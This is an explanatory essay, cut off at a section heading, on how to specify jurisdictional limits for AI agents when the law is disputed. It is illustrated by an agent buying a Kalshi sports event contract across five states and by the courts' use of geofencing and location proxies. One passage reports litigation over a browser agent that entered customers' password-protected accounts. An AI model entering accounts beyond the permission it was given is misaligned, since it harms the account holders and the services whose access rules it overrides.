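# Specifying jurisdictional limits for AI agents when the governing law is contested

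## What it means to keep an agent within the law when the law is disputed

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying, filing or sending, rather than only answering questions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators borrow, describes agents as systems that "perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy". A client alert from the law firm Baker McKenzie uses that wording and gives examples, such as an agent that answers customer complaints and issues refunds, or one that schedules job interviews and evaluates the candidates. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* put more weight on independent planning in pursuit of complex goals. On either description, agents can act, which brings them under law that mattered less for chatbots, such as the law of contract, agency and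 computer access.

A jurisdictional constraint is a rule that permits or forbids an agent's act according to which state's law applies to it. "State" here covers both countries and the members of a federation, such as Nevada. A developer might write the constraint like this:

> The agent may place an order unless applicable law forbids it.

Most of that sentence is easy to turn into software. A developer can define an order and keep a list of the orders each state forbids. The word "applicable" is the difficult part, because somebody must first decide which state's law applies.

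OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company's models should behave, contains a rule of this kind. A passage headed "Comply with applicable laws" requires models to operate within legal constraints that may depend on "the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". When the developer is in California and the user is in Nevada, that phrase covers both states without ranking them. The rest of the passage deals with text. If local law forces a model to leave something out of a response, the response must indicate what kind of information is missing and why. An agent has no similar option with a purchase, which it either makes or doesn't make. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026 but kept the word "applicable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the new text gives more emphasis to "violating applicable laws"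 when explaining the purpose of its highest-ranking rules.

### One purchase, five states

Suppose a New Jersey resident visiting Nevada tells an agent to buy a contract that pays a fixed sum if a named team wins a football game. The agent uses a web browser running on a server in Virginia, the agent's developer is in California, and the exchange that sells the contract is in New York. Courts for New Jersey and Nevada have disagreed on whether state gambling law applies to such contracts. Their disagreement is part of a wider split that Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, expects the US Supreme Court to resolve.

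Each of the five states has some tie to the purchase.

| Fact | State | Argument for applying that state's law |
|---|---|---|
| The user's home | New Jersey | The state protects its residents, and the loss would fall on one of them |
| The user's position when giving the instruction | Nevada | The user's conduct takes place there |
| The agent's browser | Virginia | The order leaves from a machine there |
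| The developer | California | The people who built and configured the agent work there |
| The exchange | New York | The seller accepts the order and performs the contract there |

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a case to a state's law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building AI systems that comply with law, lists several options: where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, the deployer, the user or other people affected by the act are located. The survey leaves open who has the authority to choose among these, and names legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. A developer who specifies only "applicable law" leaves that choice to the agent, probably without meaning to.

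### Making law, hearing cases, enforcing judgments

In everyday speech, "jurisdiction" refers to three powers: the power to prescribe (make law for people and conduct), the power to adjudicate (hear a case), and the power to enforce (compel obedience, for example by seizing money). States distinguish these powers in practice, and customary international law (the unwritten rules that states follow from a sense of legal obligation) limits each of them differently, as Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) explains.

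The power to make law has the loosest limits. Baker McKenzie (2025), an article for lawyers who advise internet businesses, observes that countries have accepted no meaningful geographical limit on it, and that antitrust, consumer and privacy statutes often cover people who act abroad. Enforcement is much more territorial, since one country may not send its police or bailiffs into another without consent. There is less agreement about the power to hear cases. Baker McKenzie treats it as largely territorial too, but the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, a summary of US law by the American Law Institute, takes the view that customary international law does not constrain it.

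In the football purchase, Nevada could pass a gambling statute that covers the California developer and still have no court able to hear a case against that developer. Many of California's privacy laws, for example, cover companies in other states and countries, but a California court can hear a case against such a company only if it has targeted consumers in California. A passive website or a nationwide advertisement does not count as targeting. Once a court in the United States has given judgment, other states must honour it, even if their own law would not have allowed the claim. Countries have no such duty to one another, and California enforces foreign money awards but not foreign injunctions.

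Companies manage legal risk by studying the law of the places they target or where they keep assets, and they worry less about the law elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it does not establish whether a purchase is lawful. A developer who wants an agent to avoid litigation would write different constraints from one who wants it to obey the law, and the phrase "comply with applicable law" does not specify which goal the developer had in mind.

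### How a court picks one law

Choice of law is the set of rules a court uses to pick the governing law when a case touches more than one state. A court applies these rules only after it has the case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls the distinction between jurisdiction and choice of law foundational for any AI system that does legal work. The paper treats which court may hear a dispute as a question of procedural law, and which country's law decides it as a question of private international law. A Nevada court, for example, can hear a claim and decide it under New York law.

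Suppose the team wins, the exchange refuses to pay and the buyer sues in Nevada. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Choice of Law* sets out the steps a US court would follow. The court first compares the laws of the connected states, and if they do not conflict, it stops there. If they do, it looks for a statute of its own state that settles which law applies. If there is none, it applies its own law to procedural issues and generally applies the law named in the parties' contract to substantive ones. Each issue is governed by one law, but different issues in the same lawsuit can be governed by different laws, so the Nevada court might use New York law to decide what the exchange owed and Nevada law to decide how witnesses give evidence.

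If the contract names no law, courts differ in how they choose one. The traditional rule applies the law of the place where the parties made the contract. Most US states now follow the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A few use interest analysis, in which a judge considers the purpose of each state's law and whether that state has an interest in applying it. In the primer's example, a state that caps damages at $1 million has an interest in applying the cap when the defendant lives there and would pay less, but not when its only resident in the case is the plaintiff, whom the cap would hurt. When two states both have an interest, most courts that use this method apply their own law.

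Even in private disputes, which law applies can depend on where somebody files the suit. A judge can start from the court the case is in, but an agent about to place an order can't, because nobody has sued yet and perhaps nobody ever will.

### Why several regulators can bind the same act

Gambling statutes work differently from contract law. Dodge (2008), in *The Public-Private Distinction in the Conflict of Laws*, cites the historian Morton Horwitz, who held that the divide between public and private law fully emerged in the nineteenth century, when legal thinkers tried to separate constitutional, criminal and regulatory law from the law of private transactions. Choice of law developed as part of private law. Courts will apply foreign law to the claims before them, but they will not apply foreign penal, revenue or other public laws, according to *Foreign Public Law and the Colour of Comity*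 (2023). American lawyers call this the public law taboo. *Using Foreign Choice-of-Law Clauses to Avoid U.S. Law* notes that even a US court that upheld a contract clause choosing foreign law would be unlikely to apply another nation's criminal, tax, antitrust, anti-discrimination or securities law.

*Foreign Public Law and the Colour of Comity* criticizes the practice. It treats reciprocity as the only plausible justification, and asks why courts in common law countries then pay so little attention to how the other country's courts behave. But courts still follow the practice, and this changes the problem for an agent because no court chooses between the regulators' statutes. A Nevada prosecutor considers whether the purchase broke Nevada law, and a New Jersey official considers whether it broke New Jersey law. Both can conclude that their own statute covers the purchase, and neither conclusion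 overrides the other.

The accepted grounds for making law permit this overlap. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a state may make law for conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part on its territory, for outside conduct that has or is meant to have a substantial effect there, and for the activities of its nationals anywhere. The sections of the Restatement (Fourth) reproduced on the open casebook platform H2O keep both territory and substantial effects as grounds. An act that begins in one state and has its effects in another satisfies both tests. These texts concern countries. The federal constitution places further limits on US states, but it does not assign each act to a single state either.

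Statutes within one state also differ in regulatory reach, meaning the people, places and acts that a regulatory or criminal statute claims to cover. Baker McKenzie's article on internet businesses gives examples from California. The state's wiretap statute covers people anywhere, so long as the communication passes through California or someone sends or receives it there. The statute on electronic tracking devices covers only a "person or entity in this state". The online privacy act applies based on the consumer's residence and binds website operators wherever they are. If Nevada and New Jersey wrote their gambling laws on these three patterns, some New Jersey rules would still apply to a New Jersey resident visiting Nevada, and others would not. A constraint that uses one connecting factor for all purposes will therefore misstate the reach of some statutes.

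A contract clause cannot settle which laws bind the agent. The exchange's terms may specify New York law, and courts in most countries respect such choices, but only on matters the parties are free to settle between themselves. Consumer protection, privacy, competition and criminal law are mandatory, which means they apply whatever the contract provides. With one click, the agent in Virginia can therefore form a contract under New York law and commit an offence under Nevada law.

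### What exactly is in dispute

Lawyers and engineers both describe the law in such cases as "unclear", and the word covers at least four different contests.

Sometimes the user's location is uncertain. For example, the exchange receives a connection from Virginia, the user's billing address is in New Jersey, and the user's phone, if the agent can read its location, reports a position near Las Vegas. The law may be settled in such a case, and better evidence of the user's location would resolve the problem.

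At other times everyone agrees on where everything is, but the rule that links those facts to a law is unsettled, so more precise geolocation would not help. If a user in Nevada spoke to an agent, the agent submitted an order from Virginia and an exchange accepted it in New York, a court that follows the traditional rule must still decide in which of those places the parties made the contract. Courts also disagree about what counts as substance and what counts as procedure. Transnational Litigation Blog reports that US courts have reached different conclusions about burdens of proof and about statutes of limitations, the deadlines for bringing a claim. Critics of the "most significant relationship" test complain that it makes the governing law hard to predict, and one aim of the American Law Institute's next Restatement on the subject is a less malleable set of rules. Statutes can be just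 as unclear about which conduct they cover, and Baker McKenzie suggests that lawyers start by assuming that a local law covers outside conduct with local effects.

Jurisdictional claims can also overlap, with two states covering the same act even though the facts are known and each statute is clear about its reach. In legal services, for example, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts 51 US jurisdictions with their own restrictions on who may practise law. Colorado has a policy of not prosecuting some of the restricted activity, and Utah and Arizona run regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. An agent that sorts legal problems for the public may therefore be permitted in its provider's state but not in its user's. If one state permits an act and the other forbids it, the agent can satisfy both by refusing, although somebody then goes without a lawful service.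 If one law requires what the other forbids, the agent breaks one of them whether it acts or refuses.

Finally, the validity of a law or the status of a territory may itself be in dispute. In the United States, disputes over validity usually concern preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Federal airline law prevents California from applying its online privacy act to commercial airlines. If federal law likewise preempts Nevada's gambling law for the football contract, Nevada's ban does not apply to that purchase, even if its wording clearly covers the purchase and the user is certainly in Nevada. State AI laws are also being contested. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to litigate against them, and finds no European parallel to the uncertainty this creates for companies. As for territory, Russia governs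 and claims Crimea, while most countries regard it as part of Ukraine, so knowing a user's exact coordinates there would not settle whose law "local law" means.

Baker McKenzie reports that, for routine advice, companies assume a state's law is valid and try to comply with it. That default suits a company that can afford to lose some sales. It doesn't establish whether the law is valid, and an agent that follows it will refuse some purchases that a court later finds lawful.

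A constraint needs to specify a different response to each of these. An agent can look for a missing fact, but it cannot find a Supreme Court decision that has not been made yet. If its instructions group all four under "legal uncertainty", the agent has no basis for deciding when to look further, when to refuse and when to hand the matter to a person.

### Who answers for the purchase

An AI agent cannot owe a fine, because the law puts duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, therefore compares demanding that AI systems follow the law to demanding that cows or rocks follow it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, likewise reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense, under which a computer program can be neither principal nor agent. The duties fall on people and companies: the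 user who instructs the agent, the deployer who offers it to the public, and the developer who built it.

The law has only partly settled how to divide responsibility among them. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract does not fail merely because an "electronic agent" formed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, but the statute leaves courts to decide when it is. A California statute bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously, though other defences, such as a lack of foreseeability, remain available. Baker McKenzie's alert on agents concludes that courts and regulators will generally look to the humans and companies behind the agent. The alert also describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of a browser agent that had entered customers'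 password-protected accounts. The trial court doubted that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter an account. Its order against the agent is on hold during an appeal.

Others think the existing tools are weaker than this suggests. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that it is difficult to hold a human founder vicariously liable (liable for someone else's wrong) when the agents acted autonomously. O'Keefe gives the doctrinal reason that an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, and something with no legal duties cannot commit one. There is also a practical obstacle. Existing systems can identify and authenticate an agent, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds no technical infrastructure that allocates liability between an agent's principals in real time, at the scale on which agents now operate.

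O'Keefe, who with colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that agents refuse illegal actions, distinguishes two approaches to defining what it means for an agent to act lawfully. On the "actual" approach, legislatures would impose legal duties on agents directly, with or without giving them rights. On the "fictive" approach, an agent breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe prefers the actual approach in some cases, partly because agents may soon do things that no human could do. Kolt and colleagues accept either approach and note that California and New York already use fictive wording in their frontier AI statutes, which refer to conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it.

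The fictive approach is the one a developer can use today, but it doesn't settle where the agent's imaginary human counterpart is located. The counterpart could be beside the user in Nevada or beside the server in Virginia, and whether buying the football contract is lawful may depend on which. Looking at the real people instead doesn't help much, because each has different ties. Nevada law has its strongest claim on the user, who is there. The developer has never left California, and the exchange answers to New York and to federal regulators. The same purchase may be lawful for the buyer and unlawful for the seller, or the reverse, so a jurisdictional constraint has to specify whose duties it protects as well as which state's law it follows.

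### Four ways to write the limit

Proposals for deciding which law is "applicable" fall into four groups. Under the first, the agent should follow the law of the place where the user is at the moment of the act, which here is Nevada. Under the second, the developer or a contract should fix one law in advance, such as New York's, and the agent should follow it wherever its users go. Under the third, which is more cautious, the agent should obey every law that may apply, and so refuse the purchase if any of the five states forbids it. Under the fourth, the agent should weigh which law applies, much as a lawyer would, and escalate when the answer is too uncertain, meaning that it stops and hands the decision to a person with authority to make it.

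## One purchase under conflicting rulings: Kalshi's sports contracts

The football contract in the example resembles real ones offered by Kalshi, a New York company that runs an exchange for event contracts. These contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a team wins is trading at 60 cents. A buyer gains 40 cents if the team wins and loses 60 if it doesn't. A traditional sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of each bet. Kalshi mainly matches buyers with people who hold the opposite view, though according to Vladeck it sometimes takes part in the transactions itself.

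Gambling regulators in many states regard this as sports betting without a state licence. Kalshi replies that the contracts are "swaps", a type of derivative, and that federal law gives the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, sole authority over swaps on registered exchanges. If Kalshi is right, federal law preempts Nevada's ban, and the user's location doesn't matter.

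### Why a football bet might be a swap

In everyday finance, a swap is an agreement to exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. The legal definition, which Congress added to the Commodity Exchange Act in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, is much wider. It includes a contract whose payment depends on whether an event occurs, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence" (quoted in Paul Weiss' *A Divided Third Circuit Holds That the CFTC Has Exclusive Jurisdiction*). Prediction markets and state gaming authorities are now fighting over whether event contracts fall within this wording, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains.

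Kalshi's best argument is that a football result fits this wording. A win can change a team's ticket sales, a broadcaster's audience and revenue at bars near the stadium, and the statute requires only a potential consequence. A separate provision gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps on registered exchanges. Kalshi has also argued that federal rules require it to give traders impartial access, so that excluding people in Nevada, as the state requires, would break federal law.

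The states' best argument is that this reading is far too broad. Judge Roth, who dissented when the Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi, gave the example of neighbours who bet on a game of ping-pong. Their bet would be a swap because one of them will gain money, which is a financial consequence. Trading swaps outside a registered exchange is illegal for ordinary people, so the neighbours would be committing a felony, as Morvillo Abramowitz's *A Swap By Any Other Name* recounts. Every state-licensed sportsbook would also be breaking the law. It is hard to believe that Congress, while reforming derivatives after a banking crisis, outlawed the whole sports betting industry without mentioning it.

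The two sides agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about whether to read a broad statutory definition as written or narrow it in light of the rest of the Act and the long history of state control over gambling.

An agent also can't assume that a contract is legal because it is for sale. Since 2000, registered exchanges have been able to list a new contract without prior review by certifying that it complies with federal law. A listing on Kalshi is therefore evidence that Kalshi believes the contract complies, but the CFTC may have made no finding about it.

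### Three appeals courts, two answers

A federal appeals court's rulings bind the federal trial courts in the states it covers. The Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey, ruled for Kalshi on April 6, 2026. In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*, Judge Porter (2026) wrote for a divided panel that upheld a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order that stops New Jersey from enforcing its gambling law against Kalshi's sports contracts. According to ElHachem (2026), in *Where The Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands*, no federal appeals court had previously held that the Commodity Exchange Act preempts state gambling law for such contracts.

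The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada and California, heard arguments ten days later. On August 28 it reached the opposite result in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) and let Nevada enforce its law. Judge Ryan Nelson accepted that the broadest reading of "swap" might cover sports contracts, but wrote that this reading "is not the best textual reading in context" (quoted in Gentry, 2026, *Ninth Circuit win for Nevada over Kalshi sets up potential Supreme Court*). According to the law firm Freshfields, a concurring opinion described the Third Circuit's method as a "more literalist approach to textualism".

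In a short companion ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2026) rejected, for the same reasons, a claim by Robinhood, a brokerage that gives its customers access to event contracts on other companies' exchanges. It also rejected the arguments that federal law preempts Nevada's law by occupying the whole field or because the two conflict. Robinhood had argued as well that Nevada's real complaint was with the CFTC for letting the contracts trade, but the court disagreed that Nevada should have sued the CFTC instead. So in Nevada, the CFTC's tolerance of a contract does not protect a company that passes on a customer's order, as the developer or deployer of an AI agent might.

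In September the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio and Tennessee. Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling* reports that Kalshi has asked the full court to reconsider. Kalshi made a similar request in the Ninth Circuit, which had not ruled on it by October 5.

Applied to the five states in the example, these rulings give the following picture.

| Tie to the purchase | State | Appeals court | Position in early November 2026 |
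|---|---|---|---|
| The user's home | New Jersey | Third Circuit | Ruled for Kalshi |
| The user's position | Nevada | Ninth Circuit | Ruled for the state |
| The agent's browser | Virginia | Fourth Circuit | No ruling |
| The developer | California | Ninth Circuit | Ruled for Nevada, on reasoning that binds federal trial courts in California |
| The exchange | New York | Second Circuit | No ruling |

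The entries in this table are less firm than they appear, though a developer could still turn them into a constraint. The New Jersey ruling upheld a preliminary injunction, which rests on a prediction that Kalshi will probably win. State courts do not have to follow a federal appeals court's view of federal law, so a New Jersey state court could still disagree with the Third Circuit. The Supreme Court might also reverse the ruling, and the state might then try to penalize sales made while the injunction was in force. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the justices left open whether a federal injunction protects people from such penalties.

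Judge Andrew Gordon, the federal trial judge in the Nevada case, granted Kalshi an injunction in April 2025 and dissolved it that November, though the contract, the statute and the parties had not changed. An agent using a list of permitted states from the summer of 2025 would have bought the contract for a user in Las Vegas, but by December that list would have been wrong.

### The federal government against Utah

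Utah sued in October 2026 to ban online prediction markets. On October 27 the CFTC sued Utah to stop the state's case against Kalshi and to protect federal authority over such markets (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Federal government sues Utah, seeks stop to the state’s lawsuit against Kalshi*, 2026). The next day, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies (KSL, *Feds sue Utah over attempt to ban Kalshi; AG files criminal charges*). A federal judge had already refused to stop Utah from enforcing its gambling laws against the company (ABC News, *Kalshi, founders charged, escalating fight over who can regulate prediction markets*, 2026).

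Utah charged two individuals despite the federal regulator's support. A developer who concludes that federal approval settles whether the contracts are legal would adopt Kalshi's position and some of its risk.

### What the Supreme Court and the new rules could change

On September 2, 2026, New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to hear its case. NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026) describes a conflict between dozens of states and an industry that the Trump administration backs. Two associations of gaming regulators supported the request, pointing out that New Jersey cannot apply its gambling law to a Kalshi contract that other states may still regulate (Tupikova, 2026, *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi*). By November 9, Vladeck had counted three pending petitions from two of the appeals court cases.

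Kalshi opposed New Jersey's petition on December 7. According to CoinLab's *Kalshi asks Supreme Court to deny New Jersey's petition* (2026), the company argues that new CFTC rules make the request premature. The CFTC had published two of these in October. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) explains that one removes licensed sportsbooks from the definition of "swap" with immediate effect, and the other is a proposal to add event contracts to it. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the proposal's aim as affirming the agency's view that states have no authority over prediction markets.

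The sportsbook rule addresses part of Judge Roth's objection, since a licensed sportsbook would no longer be selling illegal swaps. But it treats two very similar bets differently depending on who sells them, a distinction the statutory definition does not contain. *Kalshi Rehearing* (ReadWrite, 2026) reports that Nevada told the Ninth Circuit the proposed rules leave the dispute over the statute unchanged. Nevada has a good case, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency's reading. Kalshi can reply that Dodd-Frank gave the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission joint power to further define "swap", so courts may give their rules more weight.

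On December 4 the CFTC also approved a final rule on which event contracts an exchange may list. According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), the commission first considers whether a contract involves an activity on a statutory list: terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or conduct unlawful under federal or state law. If it does, the commission decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. If so, the contract cannot be listed or cleared. A review must start within ten days of listing and may last up to 90 days. The rule treats broad sports outcomes, such as who wins a game, as less open to manipulation than individual plays.

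The rule takes effect 60 days after publication. Exchanges will be able to use it to determine which contracts the federal regulator will tolerate, but it doesn't settle whether Nevada may punish the sale of a contract that passes. The federal test also depends on state law, because one item on its list is conduct that a state makes unlawful. If a contract is sold nationwide, someone still has to decide which state's law counts for that item.

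Congress could settle the question by amending the definition. In July, Representatives Horsford and Amodei of Nevada introduced a bill to end these sports contracts nationwide. Until Congress or the Supreme Court acts, a careful developer can only record that the rule is disputed and choose what the agent does.

### How courts turned the dispute into a location check

State courts and regulators could not wait for the Supreme Court either. The dispute is over the meaning of "swap", but when a state wins an order against Kalshi, the order has to specify which customers the exchange must turn away based on where they are.

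Nevada's wagering statutes depend mainly on location. They forbid anyone without a licence to accept a wager from someone physically in the state, and they forbid sending or relaying a wager from within it, with exceptions for licensed betting. The user's home address doesn't matter under either rule. Licensed sportsbooks in the United States also go by location, and check where a customer's phone is before taking a bet.

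An exchange can't observe the law's connecting factor directly, so it uses a location proxy, a measurable substitute. Kalshi and the states have disputed three. The first is the registered address, which the customer entered when opening the account. The second is the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and from which software can estimate a location. The third is the physical position that a phone can report using GPS satellite signals and nearby wireless networks, with an accuracy that varies by method and place.

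In early 2026 a Massachusetts state court ordered Kalshi to block customers by physical location, using a geofence that the exchange enforces continuously, rather than by home address. An appeal then put the order on hold. Geofencing fits a law that covers bets placed within the state. Blocking by home address would have let a New Hampshire visitor bet from a Boston hotel and stopped a Boston resident from betting while on holiday in a state that allows it.

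Michigan also required geofencing at first, but later allowed IP checks and registered addresses. These are easier for an exchange to use because it already has both pieces of information and doesn't need access to the customer's phone. The exchange can refuse an order if either the IP address or the registered address points to Michigan, or only if both do. Refusing when either does turns away more people whom Michigan law does not cover (overblocking), while refusing only when both do serves more people whom it does cover (underblocking).

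In August 2026 a King County judge in Washington State ordered Kalshi to remove markets on sports, elections, politics, entertainment and "mentions" (whether somebody will say a given word), but allowed it to keep others, such as commodities and climate. Kalshi geofenced the state under threat of a $120,000 daily penalty, according to *Kalshi Geofences Washington Under Threat of $120,000 a Day* (Tupikova, 2026). An agent acting for a user in Seattle would therefore need to classify the contract correctly as well as locate the user. A contract on whether a senator will mention wheat prices in a speech could be hard to classify.

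### The Nevada test purchases

Nevada provides the best evidence of how a weak location check fails. Kalshi built an in-house system for $190,000 that relied on IP addresses, and state investigators placed bets through it.

In June 2026 the Nevada Gaming Control Board asked the First Judicial District Court, a state trial court, to hold Kalshi in contempt (Dawson, 2026, *Nevada regulators push for contempt ruling against Kalshi in prediction market dispute*). The board alleged that Kalshi had not complied with an earlier order, as Marquez (2026) also reported in *Nevada seeks enforcement of court order against Kalshi*. The two sides reached an agreement in July. *Nevada Cracks Down On Kalshi While Horsford And Amodei Push A Bill* (Sheehan, 2026) presented the outcome as a victory for the regulator, which had forced the company to stop its Nevada bets.

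The dispute resumed after a few weeks. By mid-August the board was seeking $120,000 for each day that Kalshi allegedly failed to geofence the state properly, though no court had yet imposed the penalty. Two days at that rate would exceed the whole cost of the IP system. Kalshi accused the regulator of violating federal law, according to Reuters' *Prediction market operator Kalshi hits back at Nevada regulator over geofencing fine* (2026). The company also maintained that it already had a federal regulator and did not need Nevada's permission (Sheehan, *Nevada Regulators And Prediction Market Kalshi Head Toward Showdown Over Fines*, 2026).

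The parties also disputed how investigators had carried out the tests. A test purchase is informative only if people know what the tester did. An investigator who opens an ordinary account and bets from a phone in Carson City shows that the check misses ordinary customers, while one who routes the connection through another state shows that a determined person can evade it. Both results are useful, but an order to keep Nevada users out might require a company to block ordinary customers and only to take reasonable steps against deliberate evasion.

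An AI agent makes this distinction harder to draw. It may connect from another state because its developer rents servers there, without anyone intending to hide anything. To the exchange, the order looks much like one from a user evading the check. A constraint that applies only if the user "deliberately concealed" a location would not cover the purchase in the example, even though the user is in Nevada.

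### The same purchase under three tests

In the earlier example, a New Jersey resident is visiting Nevada and their agent runs a browser in Virginia. We assume that the exchange accepts orders from New Jersey because of the Third Circuit's ruling, refuses orders from Nevada, and has no instruction from a court about Virginia.

| Test | State it selects | Legal position there | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
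| Home address | New Jersey | A federal injunction stops the state from enforcing its law against Kalshi | The exchange accepts the order |
| IP address | Virginia | No appeals court ruling | The exchange must choose a default |
| Physical position | Nevada | The state may enforce its law | The exchange refuses the order |

Each test selects a different state, so a majority vote would not help. If the exchange treats unsettled states as open, the purchase passes two of the three tests, but neither of those tests covers the fact on which Nevada's statute depends. Combining the tests gives no neutral answer either, because a rule that refuses the order when any test points to a closed state blocks the purchase, while a rule that refuses only when all of them do allows it.

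Small changes to the facts affect the tests differently. If the user places the order without the agent, on a phone connected to hotel Wi-Fi, the IP address will probably indicate Nevada, and the exchange will refuse the order. The user, the contract and the law are the same, but the agent had made the user appear some 2,000 miles farther east. If a Nevada resident is instead visiting Newark, the address test blocks a purchase that New Jersey cannot currently stop, while the position test allows it.

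The user's physical location best matches Nevada's gambling law, but some other laws follow a person's residence, and location can't show whether Nevada's law is valid. A developer should therefore keep the component that estimates the user's location separate from a dated list of the states that permit each kind of contract, with the ruling behind each entry. If the Supreme Court sides with New Jersey, the developer only needs to change the list.

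### Orders that come from software

Kalshi allows automated trading through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program read prices and place orders without using the website. The customer creates a key, the program signs each request with it, and the exchange matches the signature to an account whose owner it identified at sign-up. The signature shows which account sent the order but not where the owner is. In the documentation Kalshi published in 2025, an order had fields for the contract, side, price and quantity, but none for the customer's location.

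Polymarket, a rival prediction market, relies on IP addresses to determine location. Its developer documentation describes a web address that a program can query to check whether its connection comes from a blocked region. The result will usually be correct for a trader who runs a program on a laptop at home, but for an agent on a rented server, the check returns the location of the data centre.

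The address and IP tests are the easiest of the three for an exchange to apply to software, but both fail in the example. A position test also needs a connection to the account owner. The exchange could require the owner's phone to report its position before the program may trade, or the agent could get the reading and pass it on. If the agent passes it on, the exchange would have to trust the agent's report or require one signed by the phone.

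Timing makes this harder. Suppose the user, at home in Newark, tells the agent to buy the contract if its price falls to 50 cents. The price falls three days later, when the user is in Las Vegas. A location check at the time of the instruction would have passed, so the exchange would need a new location reading just before the order, when the user may not be looking at the phone or know that a purchase is about to happen.

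## The view that an agent should follow the law of the user's location

The simplest way to remove the word "applicable" from the developer's constraint is to put a place there instead:

> The agent may place an order unless the law of the state where the user is at that moment forbids it.

Under this constraint, the agent applies Nevada law to the football contract and refuses the order. The developer needs only an estimate of the user's location and a table of what each state forbids. The agent doesn't have to interpret a contract or predict what a court would decide.

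Most travellers already follow the law of the place they are in. A New Jersey resident driving in Nevada keeps to Nevada's speed limits and would not expect New Jersey's rules to apply in a Las Vegas casino. This rule also treats people in the same place alike, wherever they live.

*Law And Borders* (Johnson and Post, 1996) argues that four reasons for basing law on borders hold offline but fail on the internet. A state has physical power over the people and property on its territory, so it can enforce its rules there. The effects of an act are usually strongest nearby. A restaurant in Rio de Janeiro, for example, takes no customers from a restaurant of the same name in Oslo. The people who live under a law have a say in making it. And a border gives notice that the rules change on the other side. All four reasons support the location view, although the third is weak for a tourist in Nevada,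 who has no vote there.

### Johnson and Post against Goldsmith

A message costs the same and arrives as quickly whatever the distance, and an internet address has no necessary connection to a place. Johnson and Post concluded that people who deal with each other online often cannot know where the other party is. One of their examples was Minnesota's attorney general, who had claimed the right to regulate gambling on a foreign web page that a Minnesota resident opened. If opening the page gives Minnesota that right, they argued, every place where somebody can open it has an equal claim, and the site must obey all their laws at once. They also expected local blocks to fail, because a determined person can make a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

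Their solution was to treat "cyberspace" as a separate place, which people enter through a screen and a password, and to let its operators and users make the rules. States would defer to those rules unless the rules harmed outsiders' vital interests. They modeled this deference on comity, the respect one state shows for another's official acts.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, replied that this argument compared the internet with an account of offline law that courts had abandoned decades earlier. More than one state can legitimately regulate the same act. The US Supreme Court, for example, had applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England, because that conduct had substantial effects in the United States. Goldsmith also thought self-government could work only for matters people may settle by contract, and could not replace criminal law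 or laws that protect third parties, who never agreed to a website's rules.

The hardest case for Goldsmith is one of the article's own examples. A Seattle company sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to two email addresses, without knowing where the buyers are or having notice of the laws there. One buyer is in Singapore, which in the example treats the novel as criminal pornography, and the other is in London, where the sale infringes copyright. Goldsmith answered that most sellers have no assets in most countries and so have little to fear from them, and that the remaining problem would shrink as filtering improved. Goldsmith also argued that newspaper publishers answer for harm wherever they distribute the paper because they can control where it goes, and that it would be fair to hold websites to the same responsibility once they could exercise similar control at modest cost.

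In 1995, Bavarian prosecutors threatened CompuServe, an early online service, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe lacked the technology to block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for customers worldwide. It then began looking for a filter that would work only in Germany.

Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, objected that rules courts developed for occasional cross-border disputes may not work when nearly every transaction crosses a border. Courts have nevertheless agreed with Goldsmith that states may regulate online acts. Whether websites could control where their content went, and at what cost, was a factual question that a Paris judge had already put to a panel of engineers in 2000.

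### What the experts told the Paris court about Yahoo

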